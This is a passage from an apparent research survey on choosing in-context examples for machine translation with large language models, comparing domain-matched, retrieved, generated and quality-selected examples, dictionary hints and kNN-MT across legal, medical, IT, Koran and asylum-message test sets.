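The farthest group produced only a third of the gain that the closest group did, even though it comes from the right corpus and is more similar to the sentence than nearly all the other training pairs. A single example from the closest group (43.4) beat ten from the next (39.7). On the Koran, similarity made almost no difference when the examples were full pairs, perhaps because few verses repeat each other's wording the way legal articles do.

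Both studies also used test sets that GPT-3.5 had filtered. Tan and colleagues prompted it to remove bad sentence pairs and included examples of what to reject. One example paired "höher sein als die Einheit" with "be greater than 1", which GPT-3.5 had labelled inaccurate. The translation is correct, because "Einheit" here means the number one. The filter may therefore have removed some specialist terms that GPT-3.5 got wrong, which are the ones a term list would help with most. It may also have removed sentences with unusual phrasing, so the overall effect on the comparison is unclear.

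### Examples written by the model itself

Generated examples also help separate general domain knowledge from close matches, because the model writes them without seeing the training data. With these examples, Gemma scored almost as well as Gemini did without help (86.0 against 86.6 in law, 88.1 against 88.2 in medicine). A model may therefore be able to draw out knowledge it already has by writing its own examples first.

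But the prompt that asked for the examples included six real pairs from the domain, to show the model what to write. Li and colleagues used the same six pairs as static examples. When they put these pairs directly into the translation prompt instead of generating new examples for every sentence, Gemini's scores were about the same and Gemma's were slightly higher, so the generated examples gave no benefit over the original six.

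When the prompt showed examples of general text instead, Gemini's gain was about half as large in law and medicine. With no examples of what to write, Gemini scored lower than it did with no help at all, falling to 83.9 in law and 83.8 in medicine, because it often failed to do the task properly. Gemma's scores didn't fall like this, so the drop may be specific to Gemini or to the wording of the prompt.

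Generated examples did help when a stronger model wrote them. With examples from Gemini, Gemma scored 86.9 in law, 88.6 in medicine and 76.6 on the Koran, which is 0.3 to 0.6 points better than with the static examples. Gemini's examples evidently contained something useful about the individual sentences, though much less than the examples retrieved from the corpus did.

### Dictionary hints for individual words

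Word lists look much more useful in older experiments. In *Dictionary-based Phrase-level Prompting of Large Language Models for Machine Translation*, Ghazvininejad, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2023) added hints to the prompt in the form "the word X means A, B, C". They tested Bloom, a 176-billion-parameter model, on four domains of the benchmark, including IT. The prompts with and without hints contained the same four static examples, so the difference in scores comes from the hints. The last row shows kNN-MT, a conventional translation model that looks up similar contexts in the domain's translations at each step and mixes the words it finds into its own predictions. All scores are BLEU.

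| System | IT | Medical | Law | Koran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom, four static examples | 23.1 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 16.9 |
| Bloom, with word hints as well | 33.6 | 50.4 | 45.9 | 20.3 |
| kNN-MT | 48.6 | 54.5 | 61.1 | 19.2 |

The hints raised the IT score by more than 10 points, but this isn't strong evidence for terminology because they covered every word in the dictionary except the 500 most frequent in the source language. Ghazvininejad and colleagues built the dictionary from each domain's own training pairs, so it included that domain's usual translations of ordinary words. A hint that "Erfüllung" means "performance" would bring a legal translation closer to its reference, yet few people would call that terminology. Under Li and colleagues' definition, much of this gain could count as style.

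The hints also affected ordinary words in general text. In one Indonesian sentence, travellers "may encounter" unfamiliar animals. The dictionary gave "facing" for the verb, and the model changed its correct "encounter" to "face", which is acceptable but no longer matches the reference. But when Ghazvininejad and colleagues shuffled the dictionary so that the hints were wrong, another large model, OPT, used fewer than 1% of them.

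On IT text, KNN-MT scored 15 points higher than Bloom with hints. Ghazvininejad and colleagues attribute this lead partly to retrieval, which can change the whole style of a sentence, while hints only change individual words. This fits the results from templates, but the two systems differ too much for the gap to measure the value of phrasing.

### When people judge the translations

*Adaptive Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (Moslem, Haque and colleagues, 2023) is more favourable to term lists, at least in its human ratings. GPT-3.5 translated English text about COVID-19 using up to five glossary terms per sentence, two similar examples, or both. Professional linguists rated 100 translations for each prompt and language on a scale from 1 to 4. The table gives the COMET score first and the human rating second. The COMET scores can't be compared with those above.

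| Help in the prompt | Arabic | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 / 2.80 | 84.0 / 3.76 | 58.7 / 3.55 |
| Glossary terms | 54.9 / 3.19 | 87.2 / 3.93 | 59.8 / 3.64 |
| Two similar examples | 57.4 / 2.89 | 90.4 / 3.77 | 61.4 / 3.50 |
| Both | 62.2 / 3.03 | 91.1 / 3.84 | 60.2 / 3.55 |

COMET scores were higher with the examples than with the glossary in all three languages, but the linguists favoured the glossary each time. They thought the examples alone made hardly any difference in Spanish and made the French slightly worse. If examples mostly bring a translation closer to the wording of its reference, this may improve scores on a reference-based metric more than human ratings. A later section discusses whether matching a corpus's style makes a translation better.

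The human ratings come from small samples, and the glossary had an unfair advantage. Moslem and colleagues compiled it automatically from the dataset they tested on, including the reference translations, and kept terms that occurred at least twice. A glossary compiled without the test data would fit the text less well. Even so, the Arabic result is hard to dismiss, since the glossary raised the rating by 0.39 points and the examples raised it by 0.09.

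The linguists also checked whether each translation used the glossary's terms. In Arabic, GPT-3.5 used 67% of them without examples or the glossary, 80% with two examples and 94% with the glossary. The examples supplied some terminology, but only the terms that occurred in them. When Moslem and colleagues also listed those terms alongside the examples, the scores barely changed in most languages, presumably because the model was already using the terms from the examples.

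A term list helps only if the model doesn't already know the terms. Li and colleagues report that on the COVID-19 text of an earlier WMT terminology task, a recent model scored 87.0 COMET without any terms and 86.8 with the correct ones. This supports the earlier guess that such text is now familiar to language models. The results for GPT-3.5 therefore probably overstate how much the same glossary would help a current model.

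### Terms that a model can't know

The legal and medical texts in the benchmark have been public for years, and large models may have seen most of their terms many times. Li and colleagues therefore conclude only that large models need very little help with terminology in these domains. They call for new tests that go beyond what such models have already learned.

Their metric may also understate the value of terms. COMET scores the whole sentence, so a single wrong term in a long, otherwise good translation may barely lower the score. Tests that count terms show a large gap between systems with and without a term list. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, strong general models without a list missed most of the expected terms. In results reproduced by Liao and Melero, the best system given a dictionary used nearly all the required terms. The two tests used different texts, but that alone is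 unlikely to explain such a large gap. Specialised writing can also contain many terms. The English-Turkish science corpus that Gebeşce and colleagues built has 10,157 term pairs in 3,300 sentences, or about three per sentence.

Tan and colleagues left out IT text because its sentences are short and noisy, and Li and colleagues used the same three domains. The balance between terms and phrasing could easily differ in software. In an error message such as "The file could not be opened", most of the words belong to a reusable pattern. But masking the terms in SAP's string "Item masters in catalog" leaves only "___ in ___", which gives the model almost no information.

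## Retrieving examples that resemble the sentence

In most tests so far, examples that closely resembled the new sentence helped far more than other examples from the same corpus. To find similar examples, some programs count shared words, and others compare vectors that represent the meaning of each sentence.

### Word search and embedding search

The usual formula for counting shared words is BM25, which comes from search engines of the 1980s and 1990s. For a source sentence *Q*, it gives each stored sentence *D* the score

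```
BM25(D, Q) = Σ_q IDF(q) · f(q, D) · (k₁ + 1) / ( f(q, D) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |D| / L) )

IDF(q) = ln( 1 + (N − n(q) + 0.5) / (n(q) + 0.5) )
```

where the sum runs over the words *q* of the source. Here *f(q, D)* is the number of times *q* occurs in *D*, |*D*| is the length of *D*, and *L* is the average length of the stored sentences. *N* is the number of stored sentences, and *n(q)* is the number that contain *q*. The constants *k₁* (usually 1.2 to 2) and *b* (usually 0.75) limit the credit for repeated words and for long sentences.

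A matching word that occurs once in a stored sentence of average length adds exactly its IDF to the score, and rarer words have a higher IDF. Suppose that in a store of 200,000 software sentences, 60,000 contain "die" ("the") and 500 contain "Speichern" ("save"). A match on "die" then adds 1.2 to the score, and a match on "Speichern" adds 6.0.

This suits specialised text, where the rare words are often technical terms. But BM25 ignores word order and doesn't connect "speichern" with "sichern", which also means to save. It also scores each stored sentence separately, so the top results may all match the same part of the source. For the leaflet question about Poulvac FluFend H5N3 RG, Agrawal and colleagues found that the top results all repeated the product name. Sentences with the wording of the question ranked lower, although the model needed that wording too.

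Embedding search, which found the examples in the SAP study, compares sentences as vectors produced by a neural network. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Embedding search can match "Datei sichern" with "Dokument speichern", which share no words. But Agrawal and colleagues argue that a vector for the whole sentence can fail to capture rare words, which matter a lot in medical and IT text. For example, two error messages that differ only in the setting they name may have very similar vectors.

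Translation memories usually rank stored sentences by how many edits would turn them into the new sentence, which penalises a long stored sentence even if part of it matches perfectly. In *Retrieving Examples from Memory for Retrieval Augmented Neural Machine Translation*, Bouthors, Crego and Yvon (2024) reduced the penalty for deleting words to almost zero. On a test set with only moderately close matches, the retrieved examples then covered 64% of the source words instead of 58%, but were about 50% longer. Bouthors et al. also prompted the language model Bloom with one or three examples, and found only small differences in translation quality between examples chosen by edit count and those chosen by BM25.

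### Covering the whole sentence

To avoid retrieving the same information several times, Agrawal and colleagues re-rank the 100 best BM25 results by how much of the source they cover:

1. Give each sequence of one to four words in the source a weight equal to its number of occurrences.
2. For each candidate and each length *n*, compute the recall *R_n*, which is the weight of the source sequences that the candidate contains divided by the weight of all source sequences of that length.
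3. Choose the candidate with the highest score, (*R*₁ · *R*₂ · *R*₃ · *R*₄)^(1/4).
4. Multiply the weights of the sequences it covers by 0.1, and go back to step 2.

The process stops when the best remaining score falls below a threshold or the prompt has 16 examples.

Take the source "Klicken Sie auf die Schaltfläche Speichern" ("Click the Save button"). The same instruction for the Cancel button, which ends in "Abbrechen", contains five of the six words, four of the five two-word sequences, three of the four three-word sequences and two of the three four-word sequences. Its score is (5/6 · 4/5 · 3/4 · 2/3)^(1/4), or about 0.76. These are its scores alongside those of three other invented candidates:

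| Candidate | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Klicken Sie auf die Schaltfläche Abbrechen | 0.76 | already chosen |
| Klicken Sie auf die Schaltfläche Weiter | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Ein Klick auf die Schaltfläche Speichern sichert die Datei | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Speichern | 0 | 0 |

In the first round, the instructions for "Abbrechen" and "Weiter" ("Next") score equally. Once the program has chosen one, the other would add almost nothing new, so the program chooses the sentence that contains "Speichern" in the second round. The prompt then contains both the pattern of the instruction and the name of the button.

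The menu label "Speichern" scores zero because it contains no sequence of two or more words from the source, even though its translation might be exactly right. The formula has the same weakness as BLEU on single sentences, and Agrawal and colleagues don't describe any correction for it. A source of fewer than four words has no four-word sequence to match, so the method needs some adjustment for short interface strings.

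Re-ranking improves on plain BM25 only slightly. With 16 examples, it added 0.4 BLEU points on average for news in four translation directions. On the benchmark's IT text, *Toward domain-specific machine translation and quality estimation systems* reports an increase from 44.5 to 45.2. Sia and Duh call the gains marginal. The order of the examples can matter more. On medical development data, Agrawal and colleagues got 56.8 BLEU when they put the most similar BM25 result first in the prompt and 55.0 when they put it last.

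### Domain and resemblance in one experiment

Agrawal and colleagues used XGLM, a multilingual language model with 7.5 billion parameters, to test static and retrieved examples on four domains of the benchmark. To choose the static examples, they put each of 100 training pairs into the prompt by itself, translated the development set with it, and kept the pairs that gave the highest BLEU. The table shows BLEU scores for German-to-English translation.

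| Examples in the prompt | IT | Medical | Law | Koran | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 static, from news | 26.7 | 30.1 | 31.1 | 13.2 | 25.3 |
| 1 static, from the domain | 28.7 | 31.2 | 32.1 | 14.7 | 26.7 |
| 16 static, from the domain | 28.8 | 32.7 | 33.7 | 15.3 | 27.6 |
| 1 retrieved, from the domain | 40.5 | 52.6 | 55.5 | 13.8 | 40.6 |
| Up to 16 retrieved, from the domain | 46.6 | 56.4 | 59.6 | 17.5 | 45.0 |
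| 1 static and up to 16 retrieved | 47.5 | 56.8 | 59.6 | 17.6 | 45.3 |

Using an example that resembles the sentence helped much more than using one from the right domain. With a single static example, drawing it from the right domain instead of from news added 1.4 points on average. Replacing it with an example that resembles the sentence added another 13.9. For IT text, the two gains were 2.0 and 11.8. Li and colleagues also found that static examples did worse than retrieved ones, though by less, since they tested stronger models and scored them with COMET.

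Retrieved examples do more than bring translations closer to the wording of the references. On a small version of COMET whose scores can be negative, the IT score rose from 0.15 with one news example to 0.24 with one static IT example, 0.39 with one retrieved example and 0.67 with sixteen. The benefit of matching the domain alone is less certain, because on legal text static news examples scored slightly higher than static legal ones on this metric.

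In one IT test, XGLM was given the source sentence "Zeigt die aktuelle Datei mit Lynx an (Textbasierter Browser)". The search found the same description for the browser Opera, translated as "View the current file with Opera." XGLM produced "View the current file with Lynx (Text-based browser)". The German verb means "shows", so the model evidently took "View" from the retrieved example.

For 100 of the 2,000 IT test sentences, the search found no training sentence with any overlap, so XGLM had to translate them without examples. Adding one static example to every prompt raised the IT score by 0.9 points compared with 17 retrieved examples, a gain Agrawal and colleagues attribute to these 100 sentences. A static example is an easy safeguard for when the search finds nothing, especially with a model that might otherwise fail to recognise the task.

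On the Koran, one retrieved example did worse than one static example. The retrieved source sentences had an average BLEU overlap of 36 with the sentence being translated, the same as for medical text. But the overlap between their translations and the reference was only 10, compared with 32 for medical text. A similar German sentence helps only if its English translation is also similar to the reference, which isn't guaranteed in a corpus with several translations of the same verses.

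Prompting with a single retrieved example also worked badly on news. For German to English, the best static example gave 32.2 BLEU, while the top BM25 result gave 25.8 and the top re-ranked result gave 28.2. Using 16 re-ranked results raised the score to 32.6, only 0.4 above the single static example. News repeats itself much less than leaflets do, and much of the news training data came from automatic web collection, which produces some pairs that aren't really translations of each other. Such a pair can ruin the output. The worst single example that Agrawal and colleagues tried on news gave 1.1 BLEU, compared with 32.1 for the best.

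### Searching at every output word

Retrieval can also happen during translation, as in kNN-MT (*k*-nearest-neighbour machine translation), the system that outscored Bloom with word hints on IT text. *Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (Khandelwal, Fan et al., 2020) introduced the method, which needs no retraining of the underlying translation model.

The method first builds a store. The model reads every training pair, and at each position in the reference translation the program saves the decoder's internal vector together with the word that comes next. The vector represents the whole source sentence and the translation so far. In use, the program compares the current vector with the stored ones at every step, finds the 64 nearest, and turns their words into probabilities:

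```
p_kNN(w) ∝ Σ_(neighbours followed by w) exp( −distance / T )

p(w) = λ · p_kNN(w) + (1 − λ) · p_model(w)
```

The temperature *T* controls how strongly the closest neighbours dominate, and λ sets how much the search counts relative to the model.

Suppose the model is about to translate "Datei konnte nicht geöffnet werden" and gives "The" a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "Could" a probability of 0.2. The search finds four similar contexts. The translation began with "Could" in three of them, at distances 10, 10 and 20, and with "The" in the fourth, at distance 10. With *T* = 10, the search gives "Could" a probability of 0.70. If λ is 0.7, the combined probabilities are 0.55 for "Could" and 0.39 for "The", so the translation starts with "Could", as most of the retrieved examples do.

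Khandelwal and colleagues tried this with a very strong news translation model, using different stores. The scores are BLEU.

| Store | IT | Medical | Law | Koran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 39.9 | 45.7 | 16.3 |
| News only | 40.3 | 40.2 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| The domain's own training data | 45.8 | 54.4 | 61.8 | 19.5 |
| News and all five domains | 48.6 | 54.5 | 61.1 | 19.2 |

The news store held 770 million entries, about 250 times as many as the IT store, but it added only 2.3 points on IT text, compared with 7.8 for the IT store. A search always returns the nearest entries, but the nearest news entry to a software message may still be very different from it. The news store was at a slight disadvantage because the model had already learned from the same news data. Even so, the comparison suggests that the effects of resemblance and domain depend on each other, because close matches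 are likely to come from the same domain.

XGLM's best average in the earlier table, 45.3, ties with kNN-MT's when kNN-MT uses each domain's own store. XGLM was ahead on medical and IT text, and kNN-MT was ahead on law and the Koran. XGLM's lead on IT text disappears if kNN-MT can search all the domains, which raises kNN-MT's IT score to 48.6. The tie is weak evidence of which kind of retrieval is better, because the two systems use different models, and kNN-MT's news model already scored 38.0 on IT text without any search.

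Searching billions of entries at every word made translation about a hundred times slower. *Simple and Scalable Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (2023) describes a faster version that first retrieves similar sentences and then searches only the entries from those sentences. It runs at almost 90% of the speed of the model alone.

### Similarity or quality

Other researchers have found that similar examples help little or not at all, and that the quality of the example translations matters more. Vilar, Freitag and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Prompting PaLM for Translation*, using PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. They drew examples for news translation from a huge collection of mostly web-crawled pairs, from past news test sets, and from a small set of professionally edited bilingual articles. The German-to-English results are given in BLEURT, another neural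 quality metric, and in a human score that counts errors weighted by severity, so a lower human score is better.

| Source of the examples | Selection | BLEURT | Human error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-crawled collection | Random | 74.7 | 2.38 |
| Web-crawled collection | Most similar | 73.8 | 3.03 |
| Past news test sets | Random | 75.9 | 1.92 |
| Edited articles | Random | 75.8 | 1.89 |

Similar examples from the web-crawled collection gave the worst translations. The edited articles worked as well as examples from past news tests, even though fewer than half of the articles were news. Vilar and colleagues conclude that the quality of the examples matters more than their domain or similarity.

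They attribute the poor results of similarity search to the fact that it compares only the source sides and can't detect a wrong translation. Alignment errors also tend to cluster in particular documents or topics, so if one retrieved pair is wrong, the others often are too. Five random pairs are unlikely to all be wrong. In one case, the search found sentences on the right subject, but every translation was misaligned, and PaLM hallucinated. In another, retrieved football sentences led to a better translation than random examples did.

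Vilar and colleagues suggest that Agrawal and colleagues may have reached a different conclusion partly because they relied on BLEU. That can't be the main reason, since COMET scores for IT, medicine and law also rose sharply with retrieved examples.

Poor alignment doesn't explain every negative result. *Multilingual Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that similar examples did no better than random ones even when the search selected them for their similarity to the correct translation.

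Zhang, Haddow and Birch (2023), in *Prompting Large Language Model for Machine Translation*, measured how well seven properties of a single example predict translation quality. They used the 130-billion-parameter model GLM-130B and general text. Similarity to the test sentences correlated with BLEU at only 0.14 when all the examples were good, and at 0.29 when the pool also contained poor ones. No property did better than 0.33, and the length of the example did about as well as any. But each example was used for a whole test set, so its similarity was an average over many unrelated sentences. We can therefore infer little from these correlations about examples chosen separately for each sentence.

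Zhang and colleagues give stronger evidence that the quality of examples matters. When they paired source sentences with random, unrelated translations, the examples almost always made the output worse, and adding more of them made it worse still. Random labels did little harm in the classification tests by Min and colleagues, so a wrong translation apparently misleads a model much more than a wrong label does.

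The quality of the examples matters for IT text as well. In *Toward domain-specific machine translation and quality estimation systems*, XGLM scored 10.4 BLEU with the best of three random IT examples and 29.2 with the best of 100. This 18.8-point gap between two in-domain examples is much larger than the two points that Agrawal and colleagues gained by replacing a good news example with a good IT one. With 16 examples the gap shrank to 1.2 points, presumably because a few bad examples matter less among many.

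The benefit of similarity also depends on how well the model knows the language. Zebaze, Sagot and Bawden (2024), in *In-Context Example Selection via Similarity Search Improves Low-Resource Machine Translation*, compared random and similar examples from a pool of 997 professionally translated general sentences. Their metric is a version of COMET, out of 100, that gives zero to empty output and to output in the wrong language. These are the scores of Llama 2 7B with ten examples, translating from English:

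| Selection | French | German | Swahili | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 86.0 | 85.0 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| BM25 | 86.2 | 85.1 | 42.6 | 45.1 |
| BM25 with coverage re-ranking | 85.8 | 85.0 | 34.8 | 33.1 |
| Embedding search | 86.3 | 85.4 | 45.5 | 46.7 |

Similar examples hardly helped in French and German but added about ten points in Swahili and Wolof. Part of the gain in Wolof came from the model using the right language more often. Gemma 7B, which was already much better at Swahili, gained less than one point in that language.

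Coverage re-ranking did no better than random selection. Zebaze and colleagues blame the lack of variety in the small pool of examples. The formula may also be a cause, because it gives a candidate zero if it shares no four-word sequence with the input sentence, and general sentences rarely share one. The method suits repetitive text much better.

Zebaze and colleagues also added up to 20,000 lower-quality pairs to the pool. Results got worse with every method, but least with embedding search and most with random selection, the reverse of what happened with PaLM. The good pairs here came from the same collection as the test sentences, so similarity search tended to find them. Whether similarity search avoids or selects bad examples therefore depends on how similar they are to the test sentences.

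Much of the disagreement probably arises because the experiments used different kinds of text. Those in which similarity made little difference used news or general sentences, where close matches are rare. To measure how repetitive a corpus is, Bouthors and colleagues linked any two sentences with an edit-based similarity above 40%. Their density score is 0% if no sentence has a link and 100% if chains of links connect the whole corpus. English-French drug documentation scored 97%, and files from the GNOME and KDE desktops scored 86% and 84%, but news commentary scored only 12%. Software text doesn't always contain many matches, though. Ubuntu's files scored just 17%, perhaps because that corpus has only about 9,000 short strings.

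A company's translation memory is usually repetitive and professionally translated, so similarity search should work well there. Data collected from the web needs filtering first.

### Selecting examples by estimated quality

Some methods combine several criteria. *CTQScorer* (2023) trains a small model to rank examples by features such as length, similarity and how predictable the text is. *SCOI* (2024) selects examples that cover the sentence's structure as well as its words.

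*Toward domain-specific machine translation and quality estimation systems* instead evaluates the examples by the translations they produce. It uses quality estimation, in which a neural network predicts a translation's score from the source text and the translation itself, without a reference translation. Here the network predicts BLEU after training first on patents and then on IT text.

For each source sentence, BM25 retrieves up to 16 examples. The program puts the first one in the prompt, has XGLM translate the sentence, and estimates the quality of the result. It then adds the next example and repeats these steps. It stops after a set number of attempts without improvement, called the patience, and keeps the translation with the highest estimate. The table gives results for the benchmark's IT test set, with COMET on a scale from 0 to 1.

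| Method | BLEU | COMET | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 static examples | 32.9 | 0.808 | 78.5 |
| 1 retrieved example, re-ranked | 40.9 | 0.799 | 1.0 |
| 16 retrieved examples, re-ranked | 45.2 | 0.822 | 1.1 |
| Estimated quality, patience 3 | 45.7 | 0.840 | 1.8 |
| Estimated quality, patience 16 | 46.8 | 0.855 | 5.2 |
| True BLEU instead of an estimate, patience 16 | 53.5 | 0.879 | 4.1 |
| Fine-tuned mBART-50 | 42.8 | 0.866 | 11.3 |

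The static examples took so long because the program tested 100 candidates on the development set.

Selection by estimated quality beat re-ranking on both metrics. With a patience of 16, it kept fewer than five examples per sentence on average. But it had up to 16 attempts at each translation, while re-ranking had one, so some of the gain may come from choosing the best of several outputs rather than from finding better examples. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of attempts.

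Choosing among the same candidates by their true BLEU score instead of the estimate gave 53.5 BLEU. No real system can do this, since it requires the reference, and choosing by BLEU favours outputs with the reference's wording. But COMET also rose, so a more accurate estimator could probably improve the translations further.

The dissertation concludes that its method outperforms fine-tuning, based on a comparison with mBART-50, a multilingual translation model trained further on the IT pairs. The method scored higher on BLEU, but mBART-50 scored higher on COMET than every version of the method that used estimated quality.

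How much resemblance appears to help also depends on the metric. One retrieved example beat 16 static ones by 8 BLEU points but scored slightly lower on COMET. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiment, which used a different version of COMET, the retrieved example also scored clearly higher on that metric (0.39 against 0.22). With 16 retrieved examples, retrieval scored higher on both metrics in both experiments.

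## How much domain, register and the number of examples matter

Agrawal and colleagues found that an example's resemblance to the new sentence mattered far more than its domain. Mutal, Rubino and Bouillon (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Factors Affecting Translation Quality in In-context Learning for Multilingual Medical Domain*. In their experiment, the source of the examples mattered more than how they were chosen, and far more than their number.

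### Three registers of medical text

Mutal and colleagues used Mistral 7B, a small open model trained mostly on English, to translate between 16 languages, ranging from French and German to Tunisian Arabic and Tigrinya. Their three test sets are all medical but differ in register. Cochrane reviews summarise clinical research for specialists. NHS24, Scotland's telehealth service, explains symptoms and treatments to the public in plain language. The third set contains short questions and instructions from clinicians to patients. Software text also varies in register, between menu labels, error messages and manuals, but this study didn't test it.

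Mutal and colleagues put up to ten examples in each prompt, drawn from the test set's own corpus, another medical corpus or the general-purpose FLORES dataset. They selected examples within each source randomly, by BM25 or by embedding search. They repeated the random selection 30 times and averaged the scores.

Without examples, Mistral averaged 51.3 chrF on the reviews, 45.2 on the health articles and 20.0 on the dialogues. Examples raised the first two scores to 55.2 and 53.3. On the dialogues, a single example found by BM25 raised the score to 48.2.

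The dialogues probably gained so much for several reasons. Their translators were free to rephrase, so in a French question about medicine for "acouphènes" (tinnitus), the word becomes "the ringing noise in your ears" in English. A model is unlikely to rephrase this way without seeing examples. The dialogues also repeat phrases. In a sample prompt, the sentence to translate and all four examples begin "I will give you a prescription for". Finally, only the dialogues include the languages Mistral handles worst, such as Tigrinya.

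Examples from FLORES consistently did worse than medical ones. Even random examples from the right corpus beat the closest matches from FLORES. BM25 and embedding search improved on random selection only when the examples matched the test set in both domain and register, and the two search methods scored almost the same.

The health articles were an exception, as searching the Cochrane reviews for similar sentences gave a higher chrF score than picking health articles at random, though COMET showed no significant difference. Mutal and colleagues suggest this is because the articles use less technical vocabulary than the reviews. In some cases, similar examples apparently make up for being in the wrong register.

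### Measuring the effect of each factor

Mutal and colleagues compared the factors with an analysis of variance. This divides the variation in the scores into a portion for each factor, a portion for each combination of factors, and a remainder that none of them explains. Partial eta squared measures the size of a factor's portion relative to that remainder:

```
η²_p = SS_factor / (SS_factor + SS_error)
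```

*SS* is a sum of squared differences. Suppose two prompts with in-domain examples score 70 and 50, and two prompts with other examples score 50 and 30. The group averages are 60 and 40, each 10 points from the overall average of 50, so *SS_factor* is 4 × 10² = 400. Each score is also 10 points from its own group's average, so *SS_error* is 400 too, and partial eta squared is 0.5. If the scores were 62 and 58 against 42 and 38, the average gain would still be 20 points, but partial eta squared would be 0.96. A high value can therefore reflect a large average gain or very consistent scores within each group.

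By a common rule of thumb, 0.01 is a small effect, 0.06 a medium one and 0.14 a large one. The values for different factors don't add up to 1, because each has its own denominator. These are the results for all the test sets:

| Factor | chrF | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Domain combined with selection method | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Selection method | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Number of examples | 0.003 | below 0.01 |

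"Domain" here means whether the examples and the test sentences came from the same corpus, so it includes register. The high value for the combination means the selection method mattered much more when the corpus matched. This removes most of the apparent conflict with Agrawal and colleagues, whose retrieved examples all came from the right domain. FLORES had only 997 sentences to search, few of which can have closely resembled a doctor's question.

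The tiny value for the number of examples reflects only the range from one to ten, because a prompt without examples has no example domain or selection method to analyse. It leaves out the effect of the first example, which more than doubled the score on the dialogues.

Mutal and colleagues also ran the analysis within medicine only, to isolate register. On chrF, the selection method scored 0.70 and register 0.50. On COMET, register alone scored only 0.001, but its combination with the selection method scored 0.74. A matching register may therefore help mainly by giving the search closer sentences to find.

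They then looked for the features of a corpus that make it a good source of examples, using translations between English and six other languages. Corpora that shared more vocabulary with the test set tended to give higher COMET scores, with a rank correlation of 0.70, but the correlation with chrF was only 0.02. Larger differences in grammar, measured by how often each part of speech occurs, correlated with lower scores on both metrics (−0.60 for COMET and −0.24 for chrF). Because the results differ so much between the two metrics, it's hard to say which feature matters most.

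Across individual prompts, shared vocabulary correlated most strongly with chrF in languages that Mistral has little ability in. The correlation was 0.85 for Tigrinya and 0.76 for Dari, but −0.29 for French. Even the best Tigrinya prompts scored below 4 chrF, though, so good examples improved those translations only slightly and they were still useless.

All these results come from one small model, scored with automatic metrics. A stronger model needs less help to recognise what kind of text it is translating, so domain could well have a smaller effect on it.

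### Naming the domain and choosing by topic

If examples help by indicating the domain, a short label might work as well with fewer tokens. Aycock and Bawden tested this with Llama 2 13B on 11 language pairs and seven domains: KDE4 software files, drug documentation, EU law, subtitles, educational videos, the Koran and TED talks. Some prompts began with a description of the domain, others with ten related keywords, and others with translated examples.

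Aycock and Bawden chose the keywords and many of the examples by topic. A program turned sentences into vectors, grouped them into 500 clusters, and found the cluster closest to each new sentence. The cluster's most distinctive words became the keywords, and its most typical sentences became the examples. The researchers mixed all the languages together and built the clusters from only four of the domains, to test the method on unfamiliar ones. The method could produce odd keywords, such as "juice" and "grapefruit" for a Koran verse about fruit, presumably from warnings in drug leaflets.

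The table gives average COMET scores for three of the domains. In all but the last two rows, the clusters included software and drug text but no TED talks. In the last two rows, the examples came from the right language pair and the pool covered every domain.

| Prompt | KDE4 software | Drug documentation | TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language names only | 67.4 | 70.8 | 70.0 |
| Wordier instruction | 69.1 | 73.8 | 71.7 |
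| Correct domain label | 70.6 | 73.9 | 71.7 |
| Random domain label | 70.0 | 73.3 | 71.7 |
| Ten topic keywords | 71.3 | 75.3 | 72.1 |
| Ten random keywords | 71.0 | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| Three examples by BM25, mixed languages | 70.6 | 73.2 | 70.6 |
| Three examples by topic, mixed languages | 74.5 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| Three examples by topic, right language pair | 75.4 | 77.9 | 73.4 |
| Three examples by BM25, right language pair | 78.8 | 81.2 | 75.3 |

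The correct label raised the software score by 3.2 points, and a random label by 2.6. Random keywords did almost as well as relevant ones. Aycock and Bawden conclude that any additional structured information helps the model focus on translating, even if it isn't relevant to the sentence.

The results with the wordier instruction support this. It asks for a good translation into the target language and gives no information about the domain, yet it worked as well as the correct domain label on TED talks and almost as well on drug documentation. On software text, it raised the share of translations in the right language from 68% with the shortest prompt to 90%. Comparing domain labels with the shortest prompt therefore greatly exaggerates the value of naming the domain.

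Topic examples improved translation quality as well as getting the model to use the right language. With three of them, 92% of the software translations were in the right language, about the same as with the wordier instruction, but the COMET score was 5.4 points higher.

When the pool mixed languages, topic selection had a higher average than BM25 and embedding search in every domain. But in translation from Lithuanian to English, BM25 beat topic selection in all six domains tested, including by 12 points on TED talks.

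Topic selection fell behind BM25 more generally when the pool contained pairs in the right languages from all the domains. BM25 then led by 3.4 points on software and came within 0.3 points of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the conventional model NLLB-200, but on TED talks it was still 10 points behind that model. Aycock and Bawden think the topic clusters are too noisy and their examples too alike. Topic selection is mainly useful when no translations from the new domain exist, and most software projects have some.

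### A translation memory of 358 sentences

Moerman, Tezcan and Macken (2026), in *Multilingual Communication in the Asylum Context*, tested whether similarity search still helps when the translation memory is very small. Their data consists of 200 short English messages for residents of asylum reception centres, such as a reminder not to leave bicycles in the corridor, with professional translations into 14 languages. Half of the messages (358 sentences) served as the translation memory and the other half (423 sentences) as the test set.

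For a message about an appointment at the medical unit, embedding search found one about a dental appointment at the same time on the same day. Random selection returned "Children's Choir On-Track". These are the average scores for TranslateGemma 27B, an open translation model from Google:

| Examples | chrF | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 88.3 |
| 15 random | 59.1 | 89.0 |
| 15 similar | 62.1 | 89.2 |

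Random examples produced a little over half of the chrF gain. They came from the same set of messages, so they could convey the format, the style and some recurring terms. The rest of the gain came from choosing examples that resembled the input. Moerman and colleagues didn't try examples from other domains, so the share that depends on domain is unknown.

Similar examples scored higher than random ones by an average of 2.1 chrF points for the eight languages with the most resources, and by 5.6 for Pashto, Somali and Tigrinya. In Tigrinya, similar examples raised the score from 14.0 to 30.0. In Spanish, random examples did slightly better.

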